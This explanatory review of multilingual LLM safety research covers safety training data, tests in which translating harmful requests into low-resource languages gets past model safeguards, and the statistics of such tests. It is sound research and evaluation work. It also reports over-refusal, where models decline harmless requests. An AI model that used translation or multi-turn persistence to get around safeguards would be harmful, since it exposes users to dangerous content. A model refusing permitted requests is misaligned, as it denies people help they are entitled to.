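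A request for help building a bomb counts as global harm. One of the local prompts, in Filipino, assumes that the Badjao, an indigenous people of the Philippines, should not receive an education. Someone who doesn't know how the Badjao have been excluded from schools might mistake it for a neutral question. The guidelines also count a question about using cannabis as local, because some countries allow it. They do the same for a sentence that calls a baby a monkey, which is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

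These cases have little in common, and the writers had trouble with the distinction. According to the guidelines, many submissions had the wrong label. The share labeled local ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, but this variation may reflect how the writers understood the label as much as differences between the languages.

### A training mixture with 15% safety data

Aakanksha and colleagues then tested whether such prompts could make Aya 23, the 8-billion-parameter model from the preference experiments, safer without making it less helpful. They worked in the six languages that both the dataset and the model cover. For each language, they took 50 global and 50 local prompts and had Command R+ write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which they mixed with 30,000 general ones, so that about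 15% of the data concerned safety.

The table shows harmful response rates on prompts translated from English into the other languages, and the results of comparisons with the original model on ordinary requests. GPT-4 judged both.

| Training | Harmful answers | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – | – |
| DPO only | 22.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Instruction tuning on preferred answers | 13.6% | 67.4% | 27.0% |
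| The same tuning, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% | 26.1% |

Instruction tuning followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7% in relative terms and raised general quality. Almost all the safety gain came from instruction tuning, since adding DPO improved quality but not safety. DPO had worked much better in the RefusEU experiments, where one answer in each pair was always a refusal and the other nearly always complied. Here, GPT-4 chose between two models' answers, which may often have been equally safe.

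The gain in quality probably came from the 85% of the mixture that had nothing to do with safety. The result shows that a model can become safer and more helpful at the same time, but not that safety training has no drawbacks. Translation got clearly worse. On a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, the final model's score fell from 32.3 to 25.7 out of English and from 37.8 to 29.5 into English. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of translation examples in the training data.

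### Why local examples may have worked better

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained versions whose safety examples were all global or all local. These are the relative reductions in harmful answers after instruction tuning and DPO, measured on the native speakers' own prompts:

| Safety examples | Reduction in local harm | Reduction in global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
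| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Training on local examples reduced local harm the most, as expected. It also reduced global harm the most, and adding global examples made the result worse. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that what a model learns about one type of harm also helps with the other. This would explain why local examples reduce global harm, but not why they reduce it more than global examples do.

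One possible reason is that local prompts are harder. A model can learn to refuse a request about bombs by reacting to the word "bomb". The prompt about the Badjao contains no such word, so the model has to learn something about intent or prejudice. Some examples labelled "local" were also probably global, which may have contributed.

Another possibility is that the local examples made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. If many harmful prompts in training look harmless, a model may learn to refuse ordinary questions. This would reduce both kinds of harm, so only a test with harmless requests could reveal the problem.

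Finally, the difference may be partly chance. After instruction tuning alone, local examples outperformed local and global examples combined by only 4.4 points on global harm, compared with 13.5 after DPO. Several runs per condition would be needed to justify dropping global examples from a training set.

Training on both kinds of example reduced harmful answers by 32.1% in French, compared with 79.0% in Arabic, and local harm in French increased. Aakanksha and colleagues do not identify the cause. All the local French examples derived from 50 prompts, and a model that varies a prompt may keep the topic but lose the local reference. The increase could also be an error by the judge, which they suspect is less reliable on local harm.

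### How much harm GPT-4 missed

Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers rate a sample of the same models' answers in the six languages:

| Model | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to native speakers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

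They describe the agreement as high, but much of it comes from answers that both called harmless. Let $g$ be the share that GPT-4 calls harmful, $h$ the share that people call harmful, and $A$ the agreement. The share that both call harmful is then

$$b = \frac{A + g + h - 1}{2}$$

For the original model this gives about 27%, so GPT-4 caught roughly 27 of every 57 answers that native speakers considered harmful, or slightly less than half. For the final model, GPT-4 caught about 12 of every 31.

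The native speakers' ratings and GPT-4's put the four models in the same order, so the training did help. Harmful answers fell by 46% according to the native speakers, close to the 53% implied by GPT-4's ratings of the sample, but the native speakers still rated nearly a third of the final model's answers harmful. The comparison of local and global examples is less certain because it relies entirely on GPT-4. If GPT-4 misses local harm more often than global harm, the figures for the two aren't comparable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also finds that model judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

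### Safety context distillation in the Aya model

GPT-4 was much more accurate on the plainly criminal requests that Üstün and colleagues used to test the first Aya model. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 93% of cases, though it too somewhat underestimated the harm.

That model initially had no safety training, so Üstün and colleagues first tried adding a preamble before every request, instructing the model to check whether the request was harmful and decline if so. With the preamble in the user's language, the model rejected 88% of harmful requests on average, with a low of 72% in Scottish Gaelic. But a permanent preamble can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. This preamble also made some open-ended text more toxic, perhaps because it listed so many kinds of harm.

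Safety context distillation keeps the refusals and drops the preamble. An early version of Aya, the teacher, received harmful requests together with the preamble and wrote refusals. Üstün and colleagues then paired each refusal with the request alone and trained the final model on these pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\,\cdot \mid s, x)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $s$ is the preamble and $y$ is the teacher's refusal. The model learns to answer harmful requests as if the preamble were there, and learns to answer ordinary ones from the rest of its training. Each language had 1,360 training requests, many of them machine-translated, and the refusals made up 3% of the training mixture.

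Annotators who read English, Arabic and Hindi judged 89% to 90% of the original model's answers harmful, and 4% to 11% of the new model's. Aakanksha and colleagues report a reduction of 78 to 89%, which seems to mean percentage points, because the relative reduction was about 88% to 96%. According to GPT-4's ratings, which cover more languages, an average of 5% of the new model's answers were harmful, compared with 12% for its teacher with the preamble.

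The refusals were often repetitive and very apologetic, and scores on general tests fell by 0.2 to 3.2 points. On ordinary requests, people preferred the original model 36% of the time and the safer one 28%, and the rest were ties. The test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, so the method may work less well on other kinds of harm.

### Smaller gains in low-resource languages

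Shen and colleagues got much weaker results in 2024 when they trained Llama 2 itself on the translated data from their reward-model experiment. The data was balanced across the same five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table also includes Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
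|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| The same tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Instruction tuning reduced the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the others. Reinforcement learning then reversed much of this reduction, plausibly because the reward model was weak. The claim that later safety training is ineffective in low-resource languages is based on experiments with this reward model.

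These harmful rates exclude irrelevant answers, which were the majority for every model except Meta's in high-resource languages. Multiplying the two columns gives the approximate share of all answers that were harmful. In the low-resource languages, that share was about 20% both before and after instruction tuning, so the training achieved even less than the 10-point drop suggests. Most of the apparent danger therefore came from a small number of intelligible answers.

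The best evidence for Shen and colleagues' pretraining explanation is that tuning on balanced safety data still gave uneven results across languages. They also tuned a version of Llama 2 that had been trained on more multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text didn't narrow the gap between them.

The untrained model was almost as harmful in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. The original Aya model was less harmful in languages it handled poorly, because it often failed to give usable answers. In Zulu, GPT-4 rated 65% of its answers harmful. The gap between languages seems to arise mainly when safety training works better in some of them than in others.

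### Does reduced toxicity carry over more easily than refusal?

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, got a much more encouraging result from English data alone. They used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then took text openings in 17 languages, chosen because they tend to provoke insults or threats, and had the models generate 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, as scored by Google's automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective API.

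| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The measure gives much higher figures than the toxicity rate of individual continuations. If each continuation is toxic with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in 25 is $1-(1-p)^{25}$, so 46.8% corresponds to a $p$ of about 2.5% and 3.9% to about 0.16%. The improvement is large by either measure, though it was smallest for mGPT in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The text also became somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' output became less varied.

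Li and colleagues contrast their result on toxicity with earlier findings that refusal transfers poorly across languages. The two may differ because reducing toxicity only requires a model to make certain words and ideas less probable, whatever the user wants, while refusing requires it to infer the user's intent from the request and then produce a different kind of answer. Wording alone may not reveal the harm, since a request for help with fraud and the harmful answer to it can both be polite.

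However, the two experiments also differ in their languages. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective supports, which are high- or mid-resource, so they could not include Igbo or Kamba. Their models might have done badly in those languages too. The study found that English training carried over best to languages in which a model could match sentences with their English translations, and models usually do this poorly in low-resource languages.

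RefusEU comes closest to comparing the two tasks directly, and it suggests that the difference between them is fairly small in well-covered languages. Training on English refusal pairs reduced harmful answers in 11 other European languages. It also cut the 8B model's toxic output from 18% to 1% on the text openings that Li and colleagues used, while training on all 12 languages cut it to 2%. The choice of languages probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice between toxicity and refusal. Settling this would require training one model on each task and testing both in the same low-resource languages.

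### Low-resource experiments of 2025 and 2026

Newer models can still fail badly in a single language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports harmful response rates on a set of difficult requests after DPO. In one set of results, the rate was 95% in Swahili, 23% in Javanese, another low-resource language, and 9% to 16% in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai and Bengali. In a second set, the rate was 53% in Swahili and no more than 10% in any of the others. The average over all languages in the first set was about 20%, so the failure in Swahili can't be seen from the average alone.

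*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds that safety data in high-resource languages help in other languages but aren't reliable without some examples in those languages, though perhaps only a few. Translation remains the obvious source of such examples, and careful filtering can matter more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment by Paul and colleagues (2025) in which general preference training on 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

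Other methods need less data in the target language. MPO, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), compares how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones in different languages and trains the model to make that preference equally strong in all of them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, MPO consistently beat DPO. Bu and colleagues (2026) train a model to represent the same request similarly in each language, without any example answers in the target languages.

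Lim and colleagues (2025) worked on Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, for which preference pairs are hard to collect. They combined instruction tuning with KTO, a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, and reduced toxicity by 99%.

Two studies in the same review found that further training can make models less safe. Max Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in the data raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points, and filtering them out reduced the effect. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that teaching a safety-trained model a new language can weaken its safeguards even if all the training text is harmless. Anyone who adapts a model to Yoruba or Wolof with ordinary instruction data should therefore retest its refusals.

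### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, so safety results mean little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. Üstün and colleagues read their safer model's answers to ordinary test prompts in English and Turkish and found only one arguable false refusal, of a request for financial advice. This is reassuring, but those prompts were clearly harmless. A harder test uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a letter warning a landlord of legal action rather than violence. On tests that include such requests, *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that its method left refusal rates close to those of the original model.

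*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a dataset of over a million prompts in 44 languages built from 2,500 harmful English requests, with a separate test set in 60 languages. Many of the harmful requests have a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording, and some versions replace a general term with a local organization, group or event.

Tests show that a model can become safer but less helpful. Between two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, the harmful response rate on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Qwen3.5-27B answered 0.4% of the harmful requests and refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones.

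The refusal figures are probably too high. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they rejected a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful to them. In principle, all the requests that the newer Apertus was counted as wrongly refusing could be among the disputed ones.

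Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their data made models more resistant to harmful requests in many languages and reduced over-refusal. The harmless counterparts plausibly helped, because a model can learn from them which details make a request dangerous. RefusEU has no such examples, so a developer who trains on it should probably add harmless requests in all 12 languages.

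## Tests of deployed models with translated harmful requests

Researchers can retrain open models such as Llama and observe what changes. They usually can't do this with commercial models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, whose makers publish little about their safety data. Outsiders can still test these models by submitting the same harmful requests in several languages and counting how many the model answers. When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in another language, researchers call this a cross-lingual jailbreak.

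### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. They used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests in English, into 12 languages. They submitted the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its answers back into English, and had people label each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English. Translation into low-resource languages raised this to 79%, which is the paper's most quoted result.

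That figure counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of four languages. The rates for single languages are much lower:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| At least one of the four | 79.0% | – | – |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

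The average of the four single rates is 35%. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, at least one attempt would have worked for

$$1 - (1-0.531)(1-0.431)(1-0.289)(1-0.160) \approx 84\%$$

of requests. The actual 79% is close to this, so GPT-4 wasn't simply failing on the same weak spots in every language. The combined figure does measure a real risk, because anyone with a translation tool can try four languages. But it compares four attempts with a single attempt in English, and it doesn't describe what happens when someone asks once in Guarani.

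By the same count, the rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. Many of the harmful answers were coherent when translated back, but they were less detailed than GPT-4's answers to a popular English jailbreak. That jailbreak worked on 56% of requests.

### How Deng and colleagues built MultiJail

Deng and colleagues began with a pilot in which they machine-translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages and submitted them to ChatGPT. The harmful response rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

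For the main test, they added 300 prompts, bringing the total to 315. Each new prompt was the first sentence of a conversation from a dataset that Anthropic had collected by paying people to attack its models. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample, with a target of more than 97% acceptable translations. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, has 3,150 prompts, including the English ones. Researchers still use it, most extensively in a statistical reanalysis of 61 model configurations.

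GPT-4 labelled the answers after Google Translate had translated them into English. On the pilot data, its labels agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.86).

| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource: Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource: Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

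Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this trend depends heavily on Bengali, where the rate was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only 8.3%, less than the medium-resource group. Under the classifications that treat Bengali as a mid-resource language, ChatGPT would have done worse in medium-resource languages than in low-resource ones. GPT-4's trend depends less on Bengali, since Swahili and Javanese still averaged 8.9%.

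The choice of requests mattered at least as much. ChatGPT's harmful response rate in low-resource languages was 55% on the 15 pilot prompts, which were written to get past safeguards, and 15% on the full set. When Deng and colleagues added a well-known English jailbreak to each request, GPT-4's rate rose to 28% in English and 41% in the other languages, and it no longer varied much with how much data a language had.

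A reader might think that 79% and 10% can't both describe GPT-4 in low-resource languages. But both teams tested the same version of the model, and where their languages overlap, they mostly agree:

| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |

The studies used different requests, translators and judges, so their agreement is reassuring. The large difference between their headline figures comes mainly from the choice of languages and from counting a request as successful if it worked in any language. Counted that way, GPT-4's rate was 27% across all nine MultiJail languages, compared with an average of 6% for a single language.

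### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, far more than earlier tests, and its results suggest that the problem is still serious. The best model gave unsafe answers to an average of 21.9% of the translated requests that it had handled safely in English, and the worst to 44.4%. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models.

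The paper shares most of its title with a study that Welo Data (2025) announced in November 2025 and covers the same number of models and languages, so it probably analyses the same answers or an extension of them. If so, the models are at least a year old. According to Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the company took harmful, controversial and harmless prompts from five existing datasets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial machine translation, with some human checks. An automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, or about 265 for each model in each language.

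Welo Data reports that the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English for some models, and by less than 6 points for others because they were already unsafe in English. It also reports that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, if a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of requests in a low-resource Indo-European language, the corresponding rate in the other two families would be 41% to 45%. A language's basic word order made no meaningful difference.

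Welo Data has a commercial interest in these results. It sells multilingual training data and safety evaluations, and its account of the study recommends that developers train on data from native speakers and that companies demand multilingual audits. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to look for confirmation from people with nothing to sell. (Commercial ties are not unique to this study. One of the authors of the 2023 GPT-4 test disclosed that he advises Snorkel AI, a company that sells software and services for AI data.)

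Migone's claims are more cautious than the company's. Migone acknowledges that the languages with the most unsafe answers also tended to have the worst translations, so the ranking of languages is confounded with degenerate translations. However, the differences between models in how they responded to these languages remained after every control Migone applied.

### What a conditional rate measures

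Let $P(H_L)$ be the plain harmful response rate in a language $L$. Migone's rate is conditional on a safe answer in English:

$$P(H_L \mid S_E) = \frac{P(H_L \text{ and } S_E)}{P(S_E)}$$

Here $S_E$ means that the model handled the same request safely in English. This is meant to isolate the effect of translation, since a model may also answer some requests harmfully in English.

The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two invented models, A and B, each receive 100 harmful requests in English and then in Swahili:

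| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in English | 5 | 40 |
| Safe in English | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful in Swahili | 25 | 40 |
| Harmful in Swahili but safe in English | 21 | 10 |
| Plain rate in Swahili | 25% | 40% |
| Conditional rate | 21/95 = 22% | 10/60 = 17% |

Model B answers far more harmful requests in Swahili, yet it has the lower conditional rate, partly because it fails so often in English that this leaves fewer requests on which translation could make it worse. The plain rate is more useful to someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers, and the conditional rate to a developer checking whether English safety training carried over.

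The conditional rate also counts only changes from safe to harmful. Model B gives 40 harmful answers in each language, so its net change is zero, but 10 of its answers changed from safe to harmful and 10 others changed from harmful to safe. This is how a conditional rate can reach 44% in a set of models whose plain rates rose by at most 25 points.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with language. Model output is often partly random, so the same English request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Asking each question twice in English would show how often this happens, and only changes beyond that rate should be attributed to translation.

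### Why nine of ten models change rank

Migone also calculated the conditional rate under three schemes that estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, even though their answers were the same.

The two invented models show how this can happen. Their conditional rates rest on different requests, 95 for A and 60 for B. The 60 that B handled safely are probably the most blatant ones, which even a weak model recognizes, while A's 95 include many that are harder to judge. One could reasonably object that this is unfair to A and compare the models only on requests that both handled safely in English. Suppose there are 58 of these, and that A answers 6 of them harmfully in Swahili and B answers 9. The conditional rates are then 10% for A and 16% for B, and A comes out ahead. (A's other 15 failures were all on requests that B had already answered harmfully in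 English.)

Both versions count only requests that were handled safely in English, and neither is wrong. Comparing models only on requests they all handled safely in English is fairer, but it leaves out the harder requests, on which model A fails most. With ten models, very few requests may be left to compare.

A scheme that moves each rate by only two or three points can also reorder many of the models, because the ten averages span 22.5 points and neighbouring models are therefore 2.5 points apart on average. A model may move only one place, so the best and worst could still be far apart under every scheme. But such a table is a poor basis for choosing between the fourth and sixth models.

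### The Stellenbosch test

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that translation alone is no longer enough to get past current safeguards. They machine-translated MultiJail into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). They then tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

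To avoid bad translations, the researchers translated each request back into English and kept only the 47 that came back unusually close to the original on three measures. DeepSeek's 17.4% in isiZulu is therefore about eight answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The filter may also have favoured short, plainly worded requests, which translate well and are probably easy to recognize as harmful.

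Language had no statistically significant effect on the harmful response rate in this test ($p = 0.089$), but the test included too few requests to provide strong evidence that language has no effect. English had the lowest rate for all seven models, which would be unlikely if language made no difference.

Marx and Dunaiski overstate how much has changed since 2023. They compare their results with a harmful response rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. The rate for translation alone can't have been that high, because ChatGPT averaged 14.9% over the three low-resource languages, and subtracting Bengali's share leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. The 83.49% figure presumably comes from the test with an added jailbreak, so DeepSeek's 13.0% in Swahili is not clearly an improvement on ChatGPT's rate three years earlier.

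The models gave harmful answers much more often in conversations of several turns. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 53% of these conversations and GPT-4o mini in 84%. In Afrikaans the rates ranged from 60% to 78%, so a persistent attacker had little to gain from switching languages.

### Fourteen requests in four West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR* (Linguistic Safety Robustness), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

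The test used only 14 requests per language. Yoruba and Igala, the best and worst of the four, differ by about three refusals. If Gemini refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, the true refusal rate could be from about 16% to 61%. Faruna argues that refusals decline as languages become rarer online, but the sample is too small to rank the four.

Faruna wrote the requests directly in each language to avoid translation errors, but the English requests were blunt, while the others placed the same intent in a cultural setting, such as folklore or local history. This difference probably exaggerates the gap, because the cultural framing made Gemini more compliant in English too. A fair comparison would use that framing in both languages.

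The other problem is the judge, a program that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an English phrase such as "I can't" or has fewer than 20 words. Faruna acknowledges that if Gemini refused at length in Yoruba, the program would have recorded compliance. The paper documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so at least some of the failures were real, but speakers of those languages would have to read the answers to determine how many.

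Faruna also defines a measure of lost refusals, $1 - R_L/R_{EN}$, where $R_L$ and $R_{EN}$ are the refusal rates in the target language and in English. For Igala this formula gives 0.61, but the printed value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates.

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harmful responses. Axadle's *Somali Was Deliberately Written Down; AI Is Learning It by Accident* describes a test by the Somali researcher Khalid Yusuf Dahir in which a small open model refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 in Somali. Most of the failures were confused or broken answers, not dangerous ones.

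### The same model with opposite results

Other tests from 2026 fall between these extremes, and some contradict each other about the same model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 requests. The model gave no harmful answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the same model's harmful response rate was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, which the paper attributes to poor understanding of Yoruba. The English rate in that test must have been at least 23%, compared with zero in the first, so the two tests clearly used requests of very different difficulty.

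The red-teaming study also found that some other models were more vulnerable in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a predecessor of the model that Faruna tested, was the most consistent of the six models. Its harmful response rate was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English and 1 point lower in Pidgin.

*A Translational Note* contrasts its 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the decline. Comparing results in a single language is fairer. In Bengali, GPT-4 answered 13.3% of requests in 2023, and Llama answered 10.7%. Because the models and requests differed, these figures aren't evidence of a trend in either direction.

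*Lumen-bench* (2026), a broader comparison, also finds that the gap between English and other languages depends on the model. It tests 30 models that can operate software tools and compares each model's results in other languages with its results in English. Under a prompt designed to encourage ethical behaviour, 14 models did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better and 12 did equally well, mostly because they never failed in either language. The difference did not hold for every language, prompt and statistical check.

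The gap also appears in languages with plenty of data. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models with spoken requests and found that 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Open models accounted for most of the difference. One of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Spanish and French, 15 points more than in English, while the proprietary models had overall rates of 3.1% or lower.

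### How the designs compare

The main tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Test | Models | Requests per language | Translation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | 520 | Google Translate | People |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT and GPT-4, June 2023 | 315 | Native speakers | GPT-4, after translation into English |
| Welo Data | Ten models, 2025 or earlier | About 265 | Commercial machine translation, partly checked | Automatic grader |
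| Marx and Dunaiski | Seven models, 2024 to early 2025 | 47 | Google Translate, only the closest translations | People |
| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash, January 2026 | 14 | None; written in each language | Search for English phrases |

Model age explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. The Stellenbosch models are probably no newer than Welo Data's, and the newest model in the table has one of the largest gaps. The choice of languages may explain more, since Welo Data tested 78 languages, including many that are rarer online than Afrikaans or Swahili. *Minionese* groups its 18 test languages into four tiers by available resources for this reason.

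Errors by the judge could also explain much of the gap between languages in some studies. *Who Bridges Safety?* had two models label the same answers as safe or harmful. They agreed on 90% to 97% of answers in English, Chinese, Italian and Thai, but on only 72% on average in six other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Afrikaans. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests in both English and Igbo. If the judge makes no mistakes in English but wrongly flags one in ten safe answers in Igbo, the measured rate in Igbo will be about 13%. Such errors are unlikely to account for the 53% in Zulu in 2023, which came from human labels.

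The low rates in the Stellenbosch test and the high rates in Welo Data's can therefore both be roughly right for what each test measured. Current evidence indicates that translation alone still gets harmful answers from some models in some languages, but it doesn't support a single figure for how often this happens.

### Tests by governments and laboratories

Independent researchers can rarely afford to hire native speakers in dozens of languages, but governments could, and several have begun to do this kind of testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. The exercise was meant more to develop a common method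 and compare model judges with human ones than to rank models. One recommendation is to label answers in more detail than "safe" or "harmful", which would help distinguish refusals from confused replies.

The report came out in January 2026, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the multilingual exercise to February 2025. It lists one later joint test by the institutes' network, on AI agents in July 2025, and found none published since, so the official multilingual results are nearly two years old.

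Laboratories test their own models before release and publish the results in system cards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers requests that touch on its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, and describes the results as mixed compared with the previous model. This overall verdict reveals little about how the model behaves in a particular language, such as Yoruba. To show that, a card would need to report the rates of harmful responses and of refusals of harmless requests for each language, along with the number of requests and the judge.

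The Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' industry body, addresses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The report states that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It adds that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. If safety training is that limited, the low rates that Marx and Dunaiski found in isiXhosa and Afrikaans suggest that refusal carries over from English fairly well, at least for plainly worded requests.

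Companies may soon publish more multilingual test results, because the New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, launched at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, ask developers to evaluate their models in multiple languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome this but warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They prefer tests designed for a particular use. For example, a chatbot that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog should be tested with questions on that subject that reflect conditions in the Philippines, rather than with a translated list of general requests.

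## Separating weak safeguards from bad translation and misunderstanding

If a model refuses to write a threatening letter in English but writes it in Swahili, the harmful response rate counts a failure without showing its cause. The model's safeguards may be weak in every language or only in Swahili. The request may also have been mistranslated, or it may sound less threatening in Swahili. Safe answers are just as ambiguous, because a model that misunderstands a harmful request can't carry it out. The cause determines whether to correct the test's translation or strengthen the model's safeguards, for example with more refusal data.

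*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to try to separate these causes. Examiners use this method to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is.

### The formula

A student's exam score depends on both the student and the questions. In the simplest version of item response theory, the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta - \beta)$, where $\theta$ is the student's ability, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues treat models as students, harmful requests as questions and safe answers as correct ones. They then add terms for language. The probability that model $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ is

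$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in language $L$ than in English |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
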